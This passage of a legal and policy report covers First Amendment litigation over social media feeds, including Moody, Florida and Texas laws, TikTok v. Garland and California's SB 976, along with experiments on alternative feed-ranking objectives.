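Only five justices supported everything Kagan wrote about feeds. One of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, added an opinion that may explain footnote 5. In her first example, people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them. The First Amendment protects that algorithm because it only carries out their choice. Barrett thought the answer might be different for an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being has decided what to exclude when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a large language model work out what that means. She advised platforms to bring as-applied challenges about particular products.

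Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the general principles but would not apply them to the feeds yet. She wanted courts to look closely at how each activity works before calling it expression.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had far too little information to compare feeds with newspapers. He would make a company prove three things before it could resist a carriage duty:

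1. It uses editorial discretion in choosing and presenting what it hosts.
2. The collection as a whole expresses some kind of common point.
3. The speech that it has to carry would affect its own message.

A feed might well fail the second part. Alito calculated that Facebook and YouTube each produce about 1.3 billion times as much data a day as an issue of the *New York Times* contains, and doubted that anyone could find a shared message in it. He also observed that algorithms do most of the curation, that the platforms had refused to disclose how they work, and that even the people who build AI systems often can't explain the systems' decisions.

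His complaint about the evidence is strong. The majority relied largely on the platforms' published standards, which show what a company disapproves of but not how much that disapproval affects the ranking. The test is harder to accept, because an opinion page that prints letters from all sides expresses no common point either, and the Boston parade was a jumble of patriotic, commercial and religious groups.

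Thomas called the majority's discussion of feeds dictum, a nonbinding remark that a court doesn't need for its decision. Alito also said the only binding result was that NetChoice had not yet proved its case. They have a point formally, but a lower court that ignored five justices' account of the law would risk another reversal.

### Back in the lower courts

Goldman (2024) predicted in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet* that a final answer was probably years away. In November 2024 the appeals court returned the Texas case to the trial judge, who was to find out how platforms' algorithms, automated tools and human reviewers work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. Nine months later, CCIA (2025) was still asking the judge to decide what the law covers before the two sides started exchanging evidence.

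The Florida case has moved faster. On 18 June, Judge Robert Hinkle refused to decide it without a trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). NetChoice and CCIA had added as-applied claims, as Barrett had advised, but Hinkle found that these covered so many companies that the groups would still have to meet the standard for a facial challenge. He had already set the trial for 8 September 2026, according to Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026*.

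Florida argued that the First Amendment did not apply, because platforms mainly show people whatever will keep them watching. Hinkle replied that footnote 5 concerns feeds that respond *solely* to behaviour. All six platforms in the motion also had standards that influenced what users saw, and the First Amendment covers this "mixed curation". But Hinkle thought how a platform uses algorithms could matter at the next stage, when a court decides whether the government's reason for a rule is good enough. A platform that mostly shows people what will keep them engaged "might well be subject to significant regulation" that would be unconstitutional elsewhere.

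Hinkle's reading is more practical than a simple choice between speech and non-speech. Almost every large feed has some content standards, so a footnote that exempted only pure engagement feeds would exempt very little. A company could also escape regulation by adding one trivial rule. Under Hinkle's approach, the company can still claim speech protection, but its claim is weaker the less its own views affect the ranking. In October 2026, the appeals court reached a result consistent with this approach when it let Florida enforce a separate law that bans social media accounts for children under 14 (White, 2026).

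Hinkle also found that two provisions of the 2021 law were probably too vague. The duty of consistency is open to arbitrary enforcement, because two people can easily disagree about whether a platform treated similar posts alike. The rule on candidates forbids platforms to use algorithms that place posts by or about a candidate "ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position than others". Every post in a feed is above or below another, so Hinkle called compliance "literally impossible" unless a platform shuts down. Florida replied, contrary to the rule's wording, that it only requires time order.

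Five years after the legislature acted, the main restrictions had never taken effect. People's feeds had not changed, and the state's lawyers were still explaining what one of the central duties meant.

### TikTok and the intermediate test

A government can win a case about a platform if it has a reason other than changing what the platform shows, as the US government did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law in 2024 that would effectively ban TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The government argued that China could collect sensitive data on TikTok's 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what the recommender system showed them.

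The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, found the law content-neutral, and used the intermediate test from *Turner*. The Court held that preventing a foreign rival from collecting the data was an important interest unrelated to what anyone posted. It also followed *Turner* in giving weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do.

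The Court didn't rely on the fear of manipulation, a justification that would have been much harder to call content-neutral. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, welcomed this, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and few platforms have an owner that answers to a foreign adversary.

The law still affected the algorithm. In January 2026 ByteDance passed control of TikTok's American service to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%, and the new company became responsible for retraining the recommender system on American users' data. Congress probably could not have ordered TikTok to rank videos differently, but it could force a change in who decides the ranking.

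### Should platforms have broadcasters' duties?

*Turner* is the most obvious model for a carriage duty, because a few platforms dominate social media and users are reluctant to leave the one their friends use. But a cable subscriber who wanted a missing station needed an antenna or a second cable company, while a social media user can install another free app in a minute. Switching is harder for speakers, who may lose an audience that took years to build. A law closer to *Turner* would help rival services, for instance by requiring platforms to let users take their contacts elsewhere, and would not need to specify which posts anyone must carry.

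Thomas and Alito want courts to consider whether platforms are common carriers, companies such as railways and telephone networks that must serve everyone on equal terms. The category would fit a private messaging service quite well, but it fits a feed badly. A telephone company connects a caller to the person they dialled, whereas a feed chooses a few posts from the thousand or more it could show, which it can't do if it treats them all equally.

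Philip Napoli's article in The Hill argues for making platforms public trustees, and a fuller version of his argument treats user data as a public resource. One person's viewing history is worth very little. The value comes from combining the histories of millions of people, and no single user can sensibly claim to own the combined data. Napoli therefore compares this data to the airwaves, which belong to the public, and argues that companies that profit from such a resource owe the public something in return.

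The argument explains well why individual property rights are a poor solution for data, but it is a weaker basis for duties about speech. Because the data come from users, Congress would first have to declare them public and then let platforms use them on conditions, so it would be taking something away in order to have a benefit to grant. Data also aren't scarce like frequencies, since many companies can hold the same facts about one person. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing drugs, so even a rule about data may have to pass a First Amendment test.

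Trouillard's argument from legal privilege avoids the first of these problems, because the government has given platforms something. Section 230 protects them from most lawsuits over what users post, and without it their business would be much riskier. On this view, Congress could ask for public service in exchange, as it did with licences. But a broadcast licence gives its holder exclusive use of a frequency, while Section 230 protects a small forum or a newspaper's comment section as fully as it protects Facebook. Kane's objection about licences also applies here, since the government may not offer a benefit in exchange for control over speech. Congress can repeal Section 230, but that doesn't mean it can offer immunity only to platforms that rank posts the way it wants. In 1984 the Court did not let Congress forbid editorials on public stations that took federal grants.

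Another proposal would classify recommendations as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. Governments may ban misleading advertisements, and may restrict truthful ones if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. A platform recommends a video to keep the user watching so it can sell more advertising, and in that sense every recommendation promotes the platform's own product.

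It is hard to treat a feed's ranking as commercial speech just because the company ranks for profit. Newspapers also choose their front pages to sell copies, and the Supreme Court has long held that a profit motive doesn't reduce First Amendment protection. Commercial speech usually means speech that proposes a sale, which a recommended sermon or campaign speech doesn't do. The category is more useful for regulating what a company tells customers about its feed. If a company advertises a feed as showing what users value most but ranks it by predicted comments, a regulator can treat the advertisement as deceptive without regulating the ranking.

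The same body of law lets governments require businesses to disclose facts if the duty is not unduly burdensome. Courts have been applying this test to the Texas and Florida rules that require platforms to explain removals. The appeals court for Florida thought millions of explanations a day were too many. Alito pointed out that large platforms already give similar explanations in Europe, which makes it hard for them to argue that the task is impossible.

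In 2020, Samples and Matzko objected to all such extensions, arguing that officials would use them to help their own side, as they had used the fairness doctrine. Texas and Florida provided good examples the next year. The main sponsor of the Texas law complained that "West Coast oligarchs" were silencing conservatives, and Hinkle found that the Florida governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks showed an aim of curbing the platforms' "purported liberal bias". A platform's owner can also tilt a feed for political reasons. *Moody* gives users no right to stop this, so they have to rely on competition from platforms their friends may not use.

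## Experiments that changed what a feed optimizes

*Moody* left open whether a legislature may regulate a feed that ranks posts only by users' behaviour. Such regulation would achieve little unless a different objective gave people a better feed, or at least a noticeably different one. Platforms have changed their objectives many times, and since 2020 researchers have run experiments big enough to measure some of the effects.

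### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would rank posts that started conversations among friends and family above videos that people watched passively. The company called this goal "meaningful social interactions", and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on the site. Software can't measure directly whether an interaction is meaningful, so engineers used a points system as a proxy. According to leaked documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30.

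*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, a study of Facebook and Twitter posts, found that posts about the opposing political side drew especially many comments and reactions, above all the angry face. It concluded that Facebook's 2018 change may have helped hostile posts, but it measured how people responded to posts, not how Facebook ranked them.

According to the leaked documents, staff of a political party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had led them to shift from 50% negative posts to 80%. Facebook later reduced the points for the angry reaction, then cut them to zero in September 2020. The *Washington Post* reported that the company's data scientists then saw less misinformation in people's feeds and no drop in activity.

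### Switching the algorithm off

The simplest alternative to a ranked feed is a chronological one. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. It included more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. For three months, some users got a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual one.

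People with the chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. On both platforms Guess and colleagues found that they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, while on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But their political attitudes did not measurably change. Two related experiments, one with fewer posts from like-minded sources and one with fewer reshared posts, had no effect on attitudes either, as Andrew Guess discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

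The comparison was flawed because, as *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The ranked feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment. This probably made ranking look better than it normally was at keeping out untrustworthy sources, and it may also have hidden some effect on attitudes.

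Other researchers see the null results as part of a pattern. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) call it a common misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to false content, and another that social media is a primary cause of polarization.

#### Why switching it on is different

A newer experiment suggests another explanation for the missing effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

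Switching on the ranked feed moved people's political views to the right. Among users who started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually call a shift of up to about 0.2 small. Switching the ranked feed off changed none of these views. Neither switch affected affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

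The likely reason is that people assigned to the ranked feed started to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People still follow those accounts after the ranking is turned off. Facebook users in 2020 had spent years following pages that the algorithm helped them find, so three months without it would not have undone its influence.

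The most important result comes from only about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment. They were older and better educated than other participants. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences but could not rule out differences in personality. The effects were concentrated among Republicans and independents, and most participants reported their own compliance. Still, the experiment gives legislators a reason to expect more from a law that applies to people before they have used a ranked feed than from one that removes the feed later.

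### What else a feed could maximize

Sorting by date is a crude alternative because it also rewards accounts that post constantly. Most proposals keep the ranking but base it on survey answers, long-term retention, the quality of each post, or approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

#### Survey answers

A platform can ask some users about particular posts, train a model on their answers, and rank posts by the answers the model predicts for everyone else. YouTube has used signals from viewer surveys for years, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024).

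*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared survey answers with engagement on Twitter. In February 2023, the study collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

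The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Users liked the ranked selection very slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

The researchers then simulated a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, −1 if not and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the ten tweets with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed.

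When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they removed much of the hostility without introducing this bias. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with thousands might do better. It also captured a single moment, and nobody used the new feed over time.

#### Long-term retention

Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set period, such as a year. Companies measure it with long-running holdout groups. At a workshop organized by Cunningham and colleagues, participants heard strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, and that adding surveys and quality measures increases it further. Platforms therefore have a commercial reason to optimize for more than clicks.

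A retention target can't be applied directly to a single post, since nobody knows which post brought someone back months later. Engineers have to find quicker signals that predict retention. People also return to products they wish they used less, so engineers can't tell satisfaction from compulsion by retention alone.

#### Item quality

A quality score measures how good a post is, regardless of who sees it. Human raters can supply the scores, and since about 2023 language models have made it inexpensive to score millions of posts.

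In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X in the summer of 2024 without the company's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including support for partisan violence, hostility to the other party and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post with at least four. Participants used X normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts lower in one group's feeds and added flagged posts to another group's feeds. Each group had its own control group.

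On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that these shifts are about as large as three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the real effect could be close to zero. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer flagged posts, but this difference was no longer present in the survey after the experiment.

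A 2024 draft of the study reported no significant effect on engagement. In the version published in *Science* in 2025, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. Science Media Centre Spain published an outside expert's caution that the study covered a short, unusually tense period and included only people who used X in a browser.

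For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements.

Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can choose the whole ranking formula. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 users over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. William Brady and colleagues gave each user one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one chronological, and one that pushed down toxic posts and people who post constantly. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before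 the election and nearly 80% after it. Users with the engagement feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party than users with the chronological feed did, but they did not post differently.

After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. The experiment is good evidence about the engagement formula it tested but weaker evidence about the formulas commercial platforms use, because Bluesky's users lean left and the researchers' engagement feed only imitated what X and Meta do.

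#### Bridging

Bridging rewards posts that people on both sides of a divide like. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 45% of each party approve of another. The first wins on average approval, 50% to 45%. If the system multiplies the two rates instead, the second wins by 0.2025 to 0.09, because a low rate from either party makes the product small.

X already uses bridging for Community Notes, the corrections that users write under misleading posts. In simplified form, its software fits this equation to people's ratings:

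rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software infers the positions from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for the approval and the note's helpfulness stays low. X displays a note only when its helpfulness is high enough, which generally requires approval from raters who usually disagree.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested bridging and related ideas in feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the normal feeds, and the others got one of five algorithms:

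- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts up for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved insults and outrage down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would find valuable.
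- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, chosen to match the user's interests.

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced a polarization index by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The clearest individual effects came from "Add News" (0.044 SD) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042 SD). "Diverse Approval", the closest to the definition of bridging above, had no statistically significant effect on polarization.

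The researchers measured ten main outcomes, and most did not change, including well-being and support for partisan violence. Even Add News did not improve knowledge of the news. If none of the algorithms had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Piccardi's similar result makes chance a less likely explanation, but both effects are very small.

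Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half made it into the analysis, and the final survey got 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that the dropouts skewed the comparison. They could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same algorithms might have larger effects if a platform adopted them.

### The price of a better feed

The organizers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge announced their results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The claim about engagement held on X, where people spent 19 more seconds a day, but daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit. Such losses are small for one person, but a company that shows ads to billions of people would notice them.

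The five algorithms also slightly worsened users' reports of their experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD overall and by 0.068 SD for Add News, one of the two that reduced polarization most. Stray and colleagues suggest this happened because negative news is unpleasant and some of the replaced posts had been valuable to users. A legislature that required feeds both to serve users and to reduce polarization could find that the two aims conflict.

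Platforms could build these systems with existing technology. Piccardi's extension added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed, even though it had to send every post to an outside server. A platform could shorten that delay by scoring posts in advance. The law is a bigger obstacle. The rankings with the best evidence score posts by their content, and one of Piccardi's eight features, opposition to bipartisanship, is an ordinary political opinion. An American court would almost certainly strike down a government order to demote it. Ranking by users' stated preferences would be easier to defend, but Milli's team only simulated it, and their version showed people fewer posts from the other political side.

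### When the stated objective is not the real one

Facebook said it was optimizing for meaningful interactions, but its ranking in effect rewarded comments and reactions of any kind. This could happen without dishonesty, because the people who announce an objective often work in a different part of the company from the engineers who choose its proxy, and the ranking system optimizes only the proxy.

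It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company chose what its feed favors. In 2023, X's ranked feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did and liberal posts 3% more often. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often. X might have chosen some of these differences, or they might have resulted from ranking posts by predicted engagement. News organizations also post many times a day, which gives them an advantage in a chronological feed. The company, then called Twitter, had published much of its ranking code that spring, but without the trained models and their data, so outsiders could not determine the cause by reading the code.

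Choosing a better proxy helps only up to a point, because a proxy usually gets worse once people use it as a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. This happens partly because a feed that selects the posts with the highest predictions also selects the model's biggest overestimates. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between its survey predictions and users' actual ratings. If that relationship is linear, a post predicted to be 2 standard deviations above average will typically be rated only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

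People also adapt to what a feed rewards. The Polish party wrote angrier posts because anger earned points. If a language model scored posts for compassion, publishers would learn to write about the same subjects in a compassionate tone. Companies can improve a survey result without improving the feed, for example by changing the wording or asking just after a funny video. A law that lets the platform choose its own metric, as the Illinois bill would, allows this.

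### What an auditor would need

An auditor can't tell from the weights alone what decides the order. X, for example, gives reports a huge weight, but reports are rare. The auditor also needs logs for a sample of users, showing which posts were available, what the models predicted for each, and which ones the user saw. With these, the auditor could recalculate the ranking without, say, predicted comments and count how many posts moved. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to running experiments that reorder feeds, explains that outside researchers have less and less access to the full pool of posts. They can reorder the posts a platform delivers but can't see which ones it left out.

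Holdout groups can show effects on people that a feed's weights and logs don't, but the groups have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* SD between two equal groups with one survey, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each. For the 0.027 SD difference in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, that is roughly 22,000 per group. Stray's team needed fewer because it surveyed people before and after and pooled the five algorithms. A platform with 100 million users could hold back 1% of them, or one million people, but it would still have to persuade enough of them to answer surveys.

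Even a perfect holdout misses some effects. If a new ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, people in the holdout group see those posts too, so the comparison understates the harm. An auditor could look for this by tracking what people publish before and after a change, but without a control group the evidence would be weaker.

### The "Better Feeds" proposal

The Knight-Georgetown Institute published *Better Feeds* in March 2025. Its expert group included researchers who had worked on ranking, and the report focused on the gaps between what companies announce and what they reward. Under its proposals, platforms would have to disclose the data and weights their recommender systems use, their measures of long-term user value, and how they evaluate the teams that design the feed. Disclosing the team evaluations would let outsiders see whether staff incentives matched the announced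 objective.

Every user could choose between recommender systems, at least one of which would have to support long-term value, and minors would get such a system by default. Platforms would also run audited, year-long holdout tests like those in the Illinois bill and publish the combined results. For governments willing to go further, the Knight-Georgetown Institute also proposes making long-term value the default for adults, measuring harms to at-risk groups, and regularly publishing samples of what people see.

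Companies can object that publishing weights helps spammers. That risk is real, but X already publishes its working weights, so at least one large platform considers it tolerable. Readers could also misinterpret the weights without seeing the predictions they multiply, and publishing data on those predictions would raise privacy and trade-secret problems. Giving an auditor confidential access to the logs would avoid most of these problems, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

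A deeper objection is that giving users what they say they want may serve them well but harm public debate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to assess long-term value partly through surveys and stated preferences. When Milli's simulated feed followed users' stated preferences, it showed them fewer posts from political opponents. The Institute could fairly answer that *Moody* bars government from deciding what is good for public debate, and that a feed people would choose on reflection is still better than one they can't stop scrolling.

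The default for minors dictates a ranking more directly than any other part, so it is also the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. It also has a loophole, because a platform that does not know enough about what benefits minors over the long term must give them a non-personalized feed, which costs far less than a year of surveys and holdout groups. Some platforms would probably choose that option, and young users would then get the kind of feed that *Better Feeds* was meant to improve on.

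## California's laws on personalized feeds for minors

Since 2024 California has passed two laws that take personalized feeds away from minors. Neither specifies what a platform's feed should achieve. The lawsuits over them have produced the most direct answer so far to the question *Moody* left open, whether a ranking based only on users' behaviour is anyone's speech.

### What SB 976 forbids

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first law, SB 976, in September 2024. It bars platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. The definition covers any feed of users' posts that a platform selects or orders based even partly on information about the user or the user's device, and it doesn't require anyone to show that the feed is addictive.

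The exceptions let minors continue to receive what they have asked for. Minors can follow or block creators, search, exchange private messages, and watch a series in order if the next video doesn't start automatically. The table applies the definition to five ways of ordering posts.

| How the platform orders posts | Without a parent's consent |
|---|---|
| Newest first, from accounts the minor follows | Allowed |
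| The same posts, ranked by what the minor has watched before | Forbidden |
| By relevance to a search the minor has just typed | Allowed, if the platform doesn't keep the search terms linked to the user |
| By how many comments each post has had from everyone | Allowed |
| By what the minor's past survey answers suggest they would find worthwhile | Forbidden |

The last two rows show that the law forbids an input but does not restrict the objective. A platform may keep its weight of 15 on comments, as long as it predicts comments for users in general. It may not use a teenager's survey answers to find more posts like B, although that is close to what *Better Feeds* recommends. The rule is blunt but fairly easy to check, because an auditor with access to the logs only has to find out whether data about the user affected the order of posts.

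If a parent consents to a personalized feed, the child's use of it is limited to one hour a day by default, and the parent can change that limit. SB 976 also regulates notifications, private accounts and the display of likes. For now, the duties apply only if a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, platforms will have to treat every user as a minor unless they have reasonably determined that the user is an adult. The state must adopt rules on age checks and parental consent by that date, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)*.

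The legislature justified the rules as a response to compulsive use. It found that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and that more than a third say they do so almost constantly. It also cited the US Surgeon General's warnings about sleep, depression and self-harm. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), by the technology writer Mike Masnick, replies that heavy use proves nothing, since children once watched a lot of television too, and that the Surgeon General also found benefits for many young people. Masnick is right that the usage figures don't show how much harm the feeds do. Courts have not yet had to weigh this evidence, because they have decided the challenges to the feed rules on other grounds.

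It is too early to know how the law affects teenagers' feeds. An appeals court suspended it for most of 2025, and a platform that doesn't know a user's age can still personalize their feed. The experiments on adults by Guess and by Gauthier suggest that teenagers would spend less time on a platform if its feed were chronological, but would see more posts from untrustworthy sources. They also suggest that the law may matter most for teenagers who have never had a ranked feed.

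### NetChoice's challenge

NetChoice, the trade group from *Moody*, sued before the law took effect. Judge Edward Davila of the federal district court in San Jose blocked the limits on notifications and a requirement that services report how many minors used them, but he left the feed rules in place. NetChoice appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting California, and because they included Texas and Idaho as well as New York and Illinois, it is harder to see the law as one party's attempt to control speech.

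In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (September 2025), an appeals court rejected NetChoice's facial challenge because the group had not shown what the law covers. NetChoice named six platforms and explained how three of them work, but the law's definition might also reach sports sites, chess sites and thousands of others. NetChoice also could not bring an as-applied challenge for its members, because whether a company's algorithm is speech depends on how it works. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion described a spectrum from algorithms that promote the platform's own message, which are probably speech, to algorithms that give users what they appear to want, which probably aren't.

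The court also held that SB 976 as a whole is content-neutral, though it considered the exception for sites limited to sales and consumer reviews a close call. It upheld the rule that minors' accounts are private by default but struck down the rule hiding the number of likes on a post. The likes rule was content-based because it let a platform show a post but not state one particular fact about it, and it failed strict scrutiny.

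NetChoice also argued that the term "addictive feed" was too vague. Nelson agreed that a ban on "addictive" algorithms with no further definition might be too vague, but the statute defines "addictive feed" without relying on the word "addictive."

### Judge Davila's order

Meta, Google and TikTok each filed an as-applied challenge on 13 November 2025, which NetChoice had been unable to do. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) presents its challenge as a direct consequence of the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Judge Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied all three requests for a preliminary injunction on 5 August 2026.

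#### The feed as a mirror

Davila first asked whether a personalized feed expresses anything, because the First Amendment would not apply if it didn't. Each company claimed, in slightly different words, that its feed conveys to users the message "we think you will find this interesting".

Davila answered that the companies hold no such view about any particular post. A model estimates from past behaviour what will keep the user engaged, and the result is a "mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A teenager's feed full of cat videos doesn't mean that executives think cats are good or that these videos are especially fun to watch.

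The companies replied that people design the system and chose to maximize engagement. Davila held that human involvement can't turn something into a message if it wasn't one already. He also found that the companies had not shown that setting an engagement objective is itself expressive. They had chosen the sentence "you will find ____ interesting" and left the software to fill in the blank, which he considered the part that involves editorial judgement.

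This part of the order depends on the evidence so far. Davila noted that further facts could show the rules are unconstitutional after all.

#### Moderation and personalization

Facebook and YouTube had won protection in *Moody* for removing and demoting posts under their own standards. The companies argued that moderation and personalization cannot be separated, so a law that restricts one restricts the other.

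Davila disagreed, because each company applies its standards first and then ranks what remains by predicted engagement. People wrote the standards, which apply to every user and carry what Davila called a "moral valence". A company that bans hate speech shows users that it thinks hate speech is bad. The predictions express no such judgement, and ranking by them can even promote self-harm material that the company condemns in its own rules.

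SB 976 does not restrict moderation, so a platform can still refuse to carry a post, as the *Miami Herald* refused to print Tornillo's reply. Meta argued that *Moody* protects Facebook's whole feed because the feed includes some moderation. Davila called this an overextension, since one expressive step in producing a feed does not make the others expressive.

#### Data and *Sorrell*

The best precedent on data for Meta, Google and TikTok was *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, which concerned Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs. Sales representatives had used the records to tailor their pitches to each doctor. The companies argued that California had likewise cut off the information they use to decide what to show each person.

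Davila distinguished the cases by what the data were for. A sales pitch is speech even without prescription records, which only make it more persuasive. On his view, a personalized feed conveys no message once the user data are removed. This distinction works only if a recommendation is not speech. If it is, SB 976 looks a lot like Vermont's law, because it stops a speaker from using facts about the listener. The laws would still differ in one way, since Vermont's singled out marketing and drug makers, while California's applies whatever the posts are about.

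### Is a prediction a judgement?

MediaPost's *Platforms Press To Halt California Ban On Recommendations* quotes Google's claim that YouTube's recommendations reflect "its own editorial judgments" about what each person will find relevant, valuable and enjoyable. A YouTube executive told the court that the system is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". A company that gives up some clicks for satisfaction has decided what its product is for. Davila would reply that the company still hasn't decided anything about the videos.

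Masnick's headline points to an awkward result, that blocking speech is protected but recommending it is not, though it slightly overstates this. Nelson suggests that an algorithm built to promote posts the platform agrees with would still be speech, and Davila ruled only on recommendations that reflect the user's interests. But the distinction between these two kinds of algorithm is weaker than the order implies. A newspaper's bestseller list is also calculated from other people's behaviour, and the editor may have read none of the books, yet a law against printing the list would plainly restrict speech.

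The Ninth Circuit's ruling on likes makes California's position harder to defend. A platform has a right to tell a teenager that 4,000 people liked a post, so it would be odd if it had no free-speech interest at all in putting that post first because the teenager will probably like it. The state can correctly answer that a platform asserts a fact when it shows a like count but nothing definite when it ranks a post. However, the majority in *Moody* described "organizing and presenting" other people's speech as expressive without requiring a definite assertion.

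Davila relied on Justice Alito's separate opinion for several steps of his reasoning, including the comparison of feeds to "dumb pipes" that emit whatever goes into them. Five justices had declined to take Alito's approach to feeds, which makes the order vulnerable on appeal, although in footnote 5 the same five left open how to treat feeds driven only by user behaviour.

Davila is more convincing about the objective than about the feed as a whole. An instruction to maximize watch time expresses no view about any post, and a company could give the same instruction for a video game or a slot machine. A court could accept this point and still find some of the resulting recommendations to be speech.

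### The right to receive speech

Even if the platform isn't speaking, the people who made the videos are, and teenagers have a right to hear them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and said that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

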